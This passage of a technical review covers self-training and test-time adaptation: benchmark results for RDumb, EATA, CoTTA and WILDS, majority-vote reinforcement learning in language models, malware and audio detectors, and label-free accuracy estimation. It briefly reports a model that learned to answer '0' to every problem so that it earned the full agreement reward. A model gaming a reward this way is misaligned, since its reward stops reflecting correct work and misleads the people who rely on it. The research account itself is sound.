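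The paper's own method, RDumb, trains on low-entropy predictions that are not too similar to earlier ones, then restores the source weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Without the resets, RDumb is the existing method ETA. EATA is ETA plus a penalty for moving away from the source weights. CoTTA uses a slowly updated teacher and restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step. The table gives average accuracy in percent for ResNet-50, a standard network. The first column is for an older stream a tenth as long.

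| Method | Older stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalization only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA and CoTTA were far more accurate than the source model on the older stream but less accurate than it on CCC-Medium. RDumb, which only adds resets to ETA, had the highest accuracy everywhere. Resets work well here because ETA's accuracy on a new corruption peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The exact reset interval mattered little, since accuracy on a separate set of corruptions was between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps.

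The method in the "normalization only" row recomputes the mean and variance of the network's internal values for each batch and does not train on the network's predictions. It accounts for 10.6 of RDumb's 21.6 points of improvement on CCC-Medium, so self-training contributes only about half of the gain. Normalization alone cannot accumulate errors because it carries nothing over to the next batch.

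With other networks, resets were usually but not always best. RDumb was more accurate than EATA on seven of nine networks on CCC-Medium and slightly less accurate on the other two. On CCC-Hard, one network scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation. EATA may have been at a disadvantage because Press and colleagues used the stream to estimate which weights to protect, whereas the official code uses clean images like those in the source data.

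PeTTA's advantage over RDumb is also uncertain. Hoang and colleagues describe their version of RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, which would be about 16 batches, whereas the original resets after every 1,000 batches. On a CCC stream where the source model's error was 83%, they report errors of 64% for PeTTA and 75% for RDumb. The original RDumb had an error of 61% on CCC-Medium, where the source model's error was also 83%. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but they do not establish that PeTTA is better on this benchmark.

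Self-training does not always collapse on a long stream. In experiments by Press and colleagues, Tent processed 100 million CIFAR-10-C images without collapsing. EATA, however, had nearly twice the source model's error on its first pass through the same kind of images when a few classes dominated each batch. The mix of classes in a batch can therefore matter more than the number of batches.

### Why entropy minimization first helps and then hurts

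Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, studied why Tent's accuracy rises before it falls. They tested whether it rises because confident predictions are usually correct, so that strengthening them helps. They took ImageNet photographs with added noise, removed every image the model initially classified correctly, and adapted the model to the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. It rose by 7.9 points even after they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses.

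The early gain therefore does not require correct pseudo-labels. Press and colleagues attribute the gain to how entropy minimization groups the images' features. They ran Tent for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images and measured how tightly the features clustered and how far the cluster centers lay from the average features of the source classes.

Clustering became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. While accuracy rose, the clusters stayed close to the source classes, and tighter clustering correlated with larger gains (0.70). While accuracy fell, the clusters moved away from those classes, and larger movements correlated with larger losses (−0.79). The final layer learned its boundaries from source features, so it misclassifies clusters that have moved elsewhere, even tight ones. These correlations across datasets do not show that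 preventing the movement would prevent the loss.

A two-dimensional model in the RDumb paper produces the same rise and fall in accuracy. With moderate noise at roughly a right angle to the signal, accuracy rises and stays high. With stronger noise, the classifier passes through the best direction and keeps turning toward the noise, where its predictions are more confident. A high-variance spurious feature has much the same effect. The weights grow throughout, but in a real network the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed, so it would be a poor warning sign.

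Changes in the model's predictions may give an earlier warning. *The Entropy Enigma* estimates accuracy without target labels by counting how many predictions change during adaptation, with more weight on those that were initially confident. Over 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average. The method relies on a link between low accuracy and poorly formed clusters, so it would miss the errors that arise when two classes form good clusters but have swapped places.

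### What an anchor costs when the shift is permanent

All the stable methods keep some link to the source model, which limits how far errors can move the adapted model away from it. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* describes the source model as the field's fixed reference for stability and preserving its knowledge as a central goal. The survey covers only shifts in which the correct label for a given input stays the same. When a change is permanent, and especially when the correct labels change too, the link to the source model can keep the adapted model producing outdated predictions.

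Resets discard useful learning along with the errors. If a camera is moved permanently to a foggy valley, RDumb must adapt to fog again after every reset. With 200 steps needed to reach peak accuracy and a reset every 1,000, it runs below peak accuracy about a fifth of the time. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, object that a fixed schedule ignores the actual risk of collapse. Their method decides when to reset and which parts of the model to restore, then tries to recover important knowledge that the reset removed.

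Resetting to the source classifier can also cause permanent errors. If the two rotating clusters have already turned by more than 90 degrees, further self-training will reinforce the wrong labels.

Engineers can use **retained source data** to keep training a model on correct labels, or use the data or stored feature averages to measure how far the model has drifted, as in PeTTA. Privacy rules and limited bandwidth often make it impossible to keep this information, and even when it is available, it describes the old conditions. PeTTA slows its updates when features move away from their source values, but a large permanent shift can also move features when the model is adapting correctly. Unlabeled data cannot always distinguish correct adaptation from harmful drift.

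**Slow-moving teachers** average out brief disturbances, such as the batches without spam, but lag behind real change. Suppose both classes in the spam example drift to the right by 0.002 per step and the teacher's boundary moves 0.1% of the way toward the student's. Even if the student always found the ideal boundary, the teacher would eventually trail it by 0.002/0.001 = 2 units, which is beyond the point of recovery in the example. A faster teacher would keep up but would also absorb errors faster. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* finds long-run degradation in several newer methods with slow teachers, under both artistic style shifts and corruptions.

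Strengthening an anchor doesn't reliably make a model more stable. When Press and colleagues doubled EATA's weight penalty for a vision transformer, accuracy on CCC-Medium fell from 38.5% to 16.5%. Without adaptation, the transformer scored 42.0%.

### Language models trained on their own majority answers

Test-time reinforcement learning trains language models on a similar kind of pseudo-label. A model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training rewards the responses that end with it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this method and the adaptation of image classifiers as parts of one field.

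He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect on a single question. If p is the probability of the majority answer before a round of training and p′ its probability after a fully optimized round, then

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the previous model. With β = 1, a majority answer with a probability of 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. Real training takes smaller steps. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already argued that this reward drives the model's most likely answer toward certainty.

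Taking more votes doesn't correct a wrong answer that the model prefers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such answers from accidental majorities, which more votes remove. For a question with two possible answers that the model gets right 40% of the time, the paper's bound implies that a majority vote of 101 responses is wrong at least 87% of the time, and a vote of 501 is wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

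In experiments, accuracy often rises at first. He et al. trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three mathematics competitions. Early on, training on majority answers worked at least as well as training on true labels. Agreement among the model's answers then kept rising while accuracy fell, both for the pseudo-labels and on the test problems. Tuning changed the timing of this decline, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the training problems.

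*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case, in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on one year's problems from the AIME competition. Agreement quickly reached its ceiling, and accuracy stopped improving at about step 125. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a smaller model trained on science questions learned to answer "0" to unrelated problems, even though its reasoning still contained the correct results. Because every response ended in 0, agreement was perfect and the model received the full reward.

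Training on a single question mostly strengthens the answer the model already prefers. He et al. trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it stayed right or stayed wrong. Yet training on any one of six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two other problems. This resembles Tent's gains from misclassified images, although earlier results had already shown that the model's answers to those two problems could be corrected.

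Other models can also serve as an external anchor for a language model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with the consensus of other models. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way on school-level word problems raised its score on a harder mathematics test by 8.5 points, compared with 10.5 points for training on true labels. In a run with a smaller model, the consensus reward clearly outperformed a reward based on the model's own majority vote. The consensus reward cannot correct mistakes that the other models share.

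The analogy with domain shift holds for the feedback between predictions and training and for the danger of treating confidence as accuracy, but it is weaker in other respects. The model that He and colleagues studied collapsed even though it was trained and tested on mathematics, so collapse did not require a change of domain. An image classifier chooses from the same few labels for every image, so it can start labeling other animals "deer". Most questions have their own set of plausible answers, so a language model must find an answer like "0" before it can give the same one to every question. Language models also fail in ways that a classifier cannot. In the same study, rewarding the probability of a whole response produced very short answers, and rewarding low average entropy produced repetitive ones.

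In mathematics and programming, self-training can use automatic checks that are usually unavailable for photographs. A computer can run a program against tests or check a formal proof, and the result does not depend on the model's confidence. He and colleagues did not test such checks, but they tried a related method called self-verification, which relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. They report early evidence that it continues to improve a model without the collapse they saw with majority answers.

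## Results on naturally occurring shifts

Researchers constructed most of the shifts described so far, for example by rotating digits, adding noise to photographs or dividing ImageNet's subclasses between two domains. These designs meet some of the theorems' conditions because, for example, a rotated digit keeps its label and the researcher chooses the size of each step. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a criminal rewrites a malicious program, nothing ensures that the shift is small or that similar examples still belong to the same class.

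### Eight datasets from practice

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight datasets from WILDS, a collection of shifts that occur in real applications. They tested three self-training methods, all of which continue to train on the labeled source examples:

- Pseudo-Label relabels each batch with the current model. The weight of the pseudo-labels starts at zero and rises over the first 40% of training.
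- FixMatch also relabels each batch and adds consistency training.
- Noisy Student first trains a teacher on the source labels until it converges, then labels all the unlabeled data at once. The student trains with strong augmentation and dropout, becomes the next teacher, and the cycle runs once more.

The table gives target scores, which are percentages except for PovertyMap's correlation. A dash means that Sagawa and colleagues did not apply the method.

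| Dataset and task | Shift | Measure | Source training only | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumors in tissue images) | New hospital | Accuracy | 82.0 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| FMoW (land use in satellite images) | Later years | Accuracy in worst region | 34.8 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| iWildCam (animals in photographs) | New cameras | F1 | 32.2 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
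| PovertyMap (wealth from satellite images) | New countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| GlobalWheat (locating wheat heads) | New fields and dates | Accuracy | 50.5 | 42.7 | – | 49.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (activity of molecules) | New molecular structures | Average precision | 28.3 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic groups | Accuracy in worst group | 66.6 | 66.9 | – | – |
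| Amazon (star ratings of reviews) | New reviewers | Accuracy for reviewer at 10th percentile | 54.2 | 52.3 | – | – |

Self-training lowered the score in 14 of the 17 comparisons. One of the three gains, 0.3 points on CivilComments, is well within the variation between runs. The other two came from Noisy Student, on Camelyon17 and FMoW. The Camelyon17 gain of 4.7 points is smaller than the 7.4-point standard deviation between runs of source training. Noisy Student's runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

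The failures did not show up in source accuracy. On Camelyon17, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch both reached 91.3% on the source hospitals, slightly above the 90.6% of ordinary source training, but at the new hospital they were 14 and 11 points less accurate than source training. Faulty code probably does not explain this, because the same implementations outperformed source training on a standard shift from photographs to sketches.

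Sagawa and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point on a separate labeled validation set. For most datasets, this set came from domains that were neither source nor target, such as another hospital. These tuning rules were stricter than those of Wei and colleagues, who used labeled target data, but an engineer with only one labeled domain could not tune this way and might get worse results.

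Sagawa and colleagues had labels for the "unlabeled" examples in four datasets, and used them to measure how much a model could gain from perfect pseudo-labels. On FMoW, perfect pseudo-labels would raise the score by 23.9 points, while Noisy Student raised it by 3.0. On iWildCam, they would raise it by 11.8 points, but no method improved the score at all. On the two text datasets, even perfect pseudo-labels would add only 2 to 3 points, so better pseudo-labels could not have helped much.

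Several of these datasets do not match the setting of the theorems. The theorem of Wei and colleagues requires a consistency penalty, which requires augmentations that preserve the label. Sagawa and colleagues used such augmentations for most of the images but none for text, molecules or wheat. Cropping a wheat photograph can remove some of the heads the model must find, and augmentation methods for molecules are not well developed. On iWildCam, the unlabeled photographs came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them target cameras, so the model trained on pseudo-labels for a different domain. The PovertyMap task is to predict a number instead of a class, and most of the theory concerns classes.

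### Why corrupted photographs gave better results

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, reached a much more favorable conclusion in the same year. They adapted trained networks to the target images without source data. For most networks, they changed only the scale and shift that follow each normalization layer. Their best method on large datasets combined hard pseudo-labels with the loss that Liu and colleagues later used to limit the influence of implausible labels. Rusak and colleagues chose the settings on four kinds of corruption that they left out of the test, then used the same settings for the other large datasets.

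The table shows the error in percent before and after adaptation. The first row gives the error relative to AlexNet's, an early image network. The last six rows come from ImageNet-D, which Rusak and colleagues built from DomainNet.

| Images | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 76.7 → 50.5 | 28.3 → 22.0 |
| Artistic renditions | 63.8 → 54.1 | 23.5 → 17.4 |
| Photographs | 40.1 → 37.3 | 29.2 → 27.9 |
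| Paintings | 65.1 → 57.8 | 42.7 → 40.9 |
| Clip art | 76.0 → 63.6 | 45.0 → 37.9 |
| Sketches | 82.0 → 73.0 | 56.4 → 51.5 |
| Infographics | 89.6 → 85.1 | 77.9 → 94.3 |
| Quickdraw | 99.2 → 99.8 | 98.4 → 99.4 |

Rusak and colleagues suspect that self-training failed on infographics and quickdraw because the starting error was high, which produces poor pseudo-labels. ImageNet-A, an extreme case, supports this explanation. It consists of photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies, and self-training raised that network's accuracy from 0% to only 0.13%, about the level of random guessing. But starting error cannot fully explain the failures. On infographics, ResNet-50 started with a higher error than EfficientNet-L2 and improved, while EfficientNet-L2 became much worse. Longer training doesn't explain this difference either, since EfficientNet-L2 adapted for one pass through the data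 and ResNet-50 for five.

The type of shift explains much of the difference between the two studies. Blur or noise changes every image in a similar way and leaves the mix of objects unchanged, so one adjustment to the network can help with all of them. Recomputing the normalization statistics, without pseudo-labels, lowered ResNet-50's relative error on corrupted photographs from 76.7% to 62.2%, more than half of the total improvement.

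A new hospital with its own staining procedure has a similar effect. When Rusak and colleagues adapted a trained network to Camelyon17, normalization alone raised its target accuracy from 63.1% to 88.0%, and entropy minimization raised it further to 91.6%. But entropy minimization lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 52.2% on FMoW and from 29.7% to 29.4% on RxRx1, a WILDS dataset of cell images from many laboratory batches. Rusak and colleagues attribute these drops to the mixture of domains in the target data, because one adjustment may not suit all of them, but they did not test this by adapting to each domain separately. In both studies, simple self-training fails on some natural shifts, and their conclusions differ largely because they emphasize different data.

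Augmentation during source training also affects the comparison, because it removes errors that self-training could otherwise correct. On corrupted photographs, self-training lowered the relative error of a heavily augmented ResNet-50 by 11.9 points, compared with 26.2 for the ordinary version. On Camelyon17, in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, augmentation that included color changes raised the source-trained model's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. FixMatch's 71.0% is about equal to the weaker baseline but 11 points below the stronger one.

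Results seem to conflict on how often to refresh pseudo-labels. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch did worse than Noisy Student because it refreshes the labels in every batch, but Rusak and colleagues got their best results by refreshing them after every step. The results may differ because FixMatch began labeling while the network was still learning the task, whereas Rusak and colleagues started with a network that was already trained. Neither study varied the starting point and the refresh rate separately.

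Even with a finished network, the number of training passes mattered. Both main methods tested by Rusak and colleagues eventually collapsed, so the team needed labeled corruptions to decide when to stop. Improvements on these tuning corruptions did not always carry over to the test corruptions. For a network with a different type of normalization, entropy minimization lowered the relative error on the tuning corruptions from 49.6% to 48.8% but raised it on the test corruptions from 55.0% to 56.4%.

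### Malware and unequal drift

Two more recent applications add safeguards against wrong pseudo-labels. *ADAPT* updates malware detectors every month and addresses a failure seen in DroidEvolver, an earlier system that also updated itself with pseudo-labels. DroidEvolver's performance dropped suddenly when other researchers tested it with a realistic share of malware.

Each month, the detector in *ADAPT* labels the new programs and keeps the labels it is confident about. It then retrains on the programs whose labels it kept and on the original expert-labeled ones, along with altered copies and blends of pairs of examples. The blending, known as mixup, is meant to keep the detector from becoming overconfident. The procedure works with neural networks and methods based on decision trees.

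The paper's method differs from ordinary self-training mainly in using a separate confidence threshold for each class. Malware changes faster than harmless software because malware writers try to evade detection. On two Android datasets, the paper found that detectors assigned the true class a lower average probability for malware than for harmless software.

Using a single threshold for both classes turns this difference into a biased training set. Suppose a month brings 900 harmless programs and 100 malicious ones. At a threshold of 0.9, the detector might correctly label 800 harmless programs and 20 malicious ones, and label another 10 malicious programs as harmless. Only 2.4% of the pseudo-labels are "malware", although the true share is 10%. A lower threshold for malware might admit 60 correctly labeled malicious programs and 15 mislabeled harmless ones, which raises the share to 8.5%.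 The 10 malicious programs labeled harmless remain in the training set, because the change affects only the examples that the detector labels as malware.

Unequal drift also makes overall error misleading. If malware makes up 10% of the programs, a detector that misses half of it and never raises a false alarm has an overall error of just 5%.

*ADAPT* reports better results than competing semi-supervised methods on all five of its datasets, which cover Android, Windows and PDF malware. Its theoretical argument is weaker than these results. The paper builds on the gradual-shift bound of Kumar and colleagues, citing measurements that show the distance from the training data growing over the first year. But the bound requires each class to move by less than the classifier's margin from one month to the next, which a growing distance from the original data does not establish. A new malware family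 can appear abruptly and then spread. This resembles the control experiment in which Kumar and colleagues gradually mixed in strongly rotated digits and found that gradual self-training hardly helped.

The measured distance also did not predict performance consistently. Drebin had the larger shift of the two Android datasets, but detection performance followed distance more consistently on APIGraph.

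### Animal sounds and the return to expert labels

*MAST* (Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) uses self-training to find animal sounds in long recordings. The detector draws a box around each animal sound in a spectrogram, an image of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. For the rainforest task, the expert labels came from 24 hours of recordings at one site in Indonesia. About 660 hours of unlabeled rainforest audio were available for pretraining and self-training. A second task used 641 recordings of birds from a national park in Spain.

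In each round of self-training, the detector first trains on its own confident boxes from the unlabeled audio, which exposes it to more kinds of background noise. It then trains again on the expert labels to correct false detections it may have learned from those boxes. Xu and colleagues run one or two rounds. The table compares the detector before and after self-training. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of animal sounds that the detector finds.

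| Test recordings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest, same day and site as the labels | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| Rainforest, other days | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.46 | 0.43 → 0.56 |
| Birds, without a shift | 0.78 → 0.67 | 0.70 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.77 |
| Birds, other dates | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.59 → 0.65 |

On other days, self-training helped at both sites, mainly because the detector missed fewer sounds. Returning to expert labels in the second stage did not prevent all the losses it was meant to prevent. Precision fell in three of the four tests, and in the fourth the detector found fewer sounds from the day and site the experts had labeled. The table compares the whole procedure with no self-training, so it cannot show how much worse the results would have been without the second stage.

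Xu and colleagues report F1 scores at new sites that are 0.24 higher than the strongest competing method's for the rainforest and 0.10 higher for birds. These gains also come from pretraining and a different detector design, so they overstate what self-training contributed.

The paper also states propositions that self-training progressively reduces the gap to the target domain and that confidence weighting reduces label noise. The gains measured on other days are consistent with these propositions but do not confirm their assumptions. For example, confidence weighting can reduce the influence of wrong boxes only if they tend to have lower confidence than correct ones.

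### Estimating accuracy without labels

Before adapting a model, an engineer would like to know whether it is accurate enough to start from. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines three common estimates of accuracy for detectors that distinguish echoes of real targets from clutter, such as reflections from the surroundings.

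**Average confidence** uses the model's mean confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. A detector with a mean confidence of 95% would have an estimated error of 5%. This works only if confidence still matches accuracy after the shift.

**Thresholded confidence** needs a labeled validation set from the source distribution. If the model's error on that set is 10%, the engineer finds the confidence threshold that 10% of the validation examples fall below. If 25% of the target examples fall below that threshold, the estimated target error is 25%. The method still works if the model is generally overconfident, but it fails if the shift produces confident mistakes.

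**Disagreement** estimates the error as the share of examples on which two models, trained separately on the same data, give different labels. If each model mislabels 20% of the examples in a two-class task, and both mislabel the same 15%, they disagree on only 10%, so the estimate is half the true error. Models trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes in this way.

Zang and colleagues use optimal transport to analyze why average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy. They relate the bias to pseudo-label shift, the difference between the predicted and true class shares. For example, if 20% of the echoes come from targets but the detector labels only 5% as targets, it mislabels at least 15% of all echoes, whatever its confidence. If its average confidence is 95%, the estimated error is still 5%. If the detector stopped reporting targets altogether but kept the same confidence,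 its true error would be 20% and the estimate would not change.

Their alternative compares the detector's output probabilities with the class shares in the training data. In their experiments on measured radar data, it outperformed the other label-free estimates. It would reveal the missing targets in this example if 20% of the training echoes also came from targets. But if the true share of targets had really fallen to 5%, the comparison would give a perfect detector an estimated error of about 15%. It would also miss the errors that occur when the two rotating clusters swap places, because their class shares never change.

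Confidence is an even worse measure of whether self-training has helped, because self-training raises confidence directly. Rusak and colleagues found that adaptation increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted photographs from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points, and from 2.9 to 18.7 points for the most severe corruptions, even though accuracy improved. An engineer who compared mean confidence before and after adaptation would tend to approve harmful updates along with helpful ones.

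Some of the theorems' conditions can still be partly checked with unlabeled data:

| Condition | Possible check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source and target overlap | Train a classifier to tell them apart | Whether the same input has the same label in both |
| The student is consistent | Compare its predictions on altered copies of an example | Whether the shared prediction is correct |
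| Each step between domains is small | Measure the distance between successive unlabeled datasets | Whether each class moved only a short way |
| The model has not collapsed | Track the share of examples it assigns to each class | Whether the true shares have changed |

These checks are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. For example, if class shares are stable, a large distance between two unlabeled datasets means that at least one class has moved far, but the distance can be small even if classes have swapped places. Expansion, separation and the teacher's error all depend on true labels.

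### What a small labeled sample can settle

A few hundred target labels can answer several of the remaining questions. For a random sample of n examples, the usual 95% margin of error for an error rate p is

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

If the true error is about 20%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or about 246 labels. The theorem of Wei and colleagues requires that the teacher mislabel at most a third of any class. If the error in a class is 20%, checking this takes about 35 labeled examples of that class, which give a margin of 13 points, just enough to place the error below a third. With ten equally common classes, this means roughly 350 random labels.

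Deciding between teacher and student is cheaper still, because only the examples on which they disagree can make a difference. Take the earlier case in which a student disagrees with its teacher on 120 of 1,000 home messages and is right on 90 of them, or 75%. To show that the student is right more than half the time, the engineer can label a random selection of the disagreements. The required number is approximately

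n = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 1.28 × √(0.75 × 0.25) )² / (0.75 − 0.5)² ≈ 38

where 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Labeling messages at random would take about 317 labels to include 38 disagreements. If the student were right on only 60% of the disagreements, the engineer would need about 259 labeled disagreements, more than the 120 available here, and would have to collect more mail.

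Such a test evaluates the particular student the engineer intends to use, which matters because training runs of the same method can differ widely, as they did on Camelyon17. But if the engineer uses the sample to choose among many students, the chosen student's score on it will be too optimistic, and a fair estimate will require new labels.

A small random sample gives a poor estimate of accuracy on rare groups. Among 250 labeled photographs of cows and camels, a 5% minority would supply only 12 or 13. If the teacher were right on about 40% of them, the margin of error would be 27 points, too wide to tell whether its accuracy on the minority is above one half. That threshold determines whether its pseudo-labels favor the animal or the background, so the engineer would have to seek out minority photographs.

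The answer also applies only to the period the sample covers. A malware detector that updates every month would need a new set of labeled disagreements each time. At 38 labels a month, that is about 456 a year.
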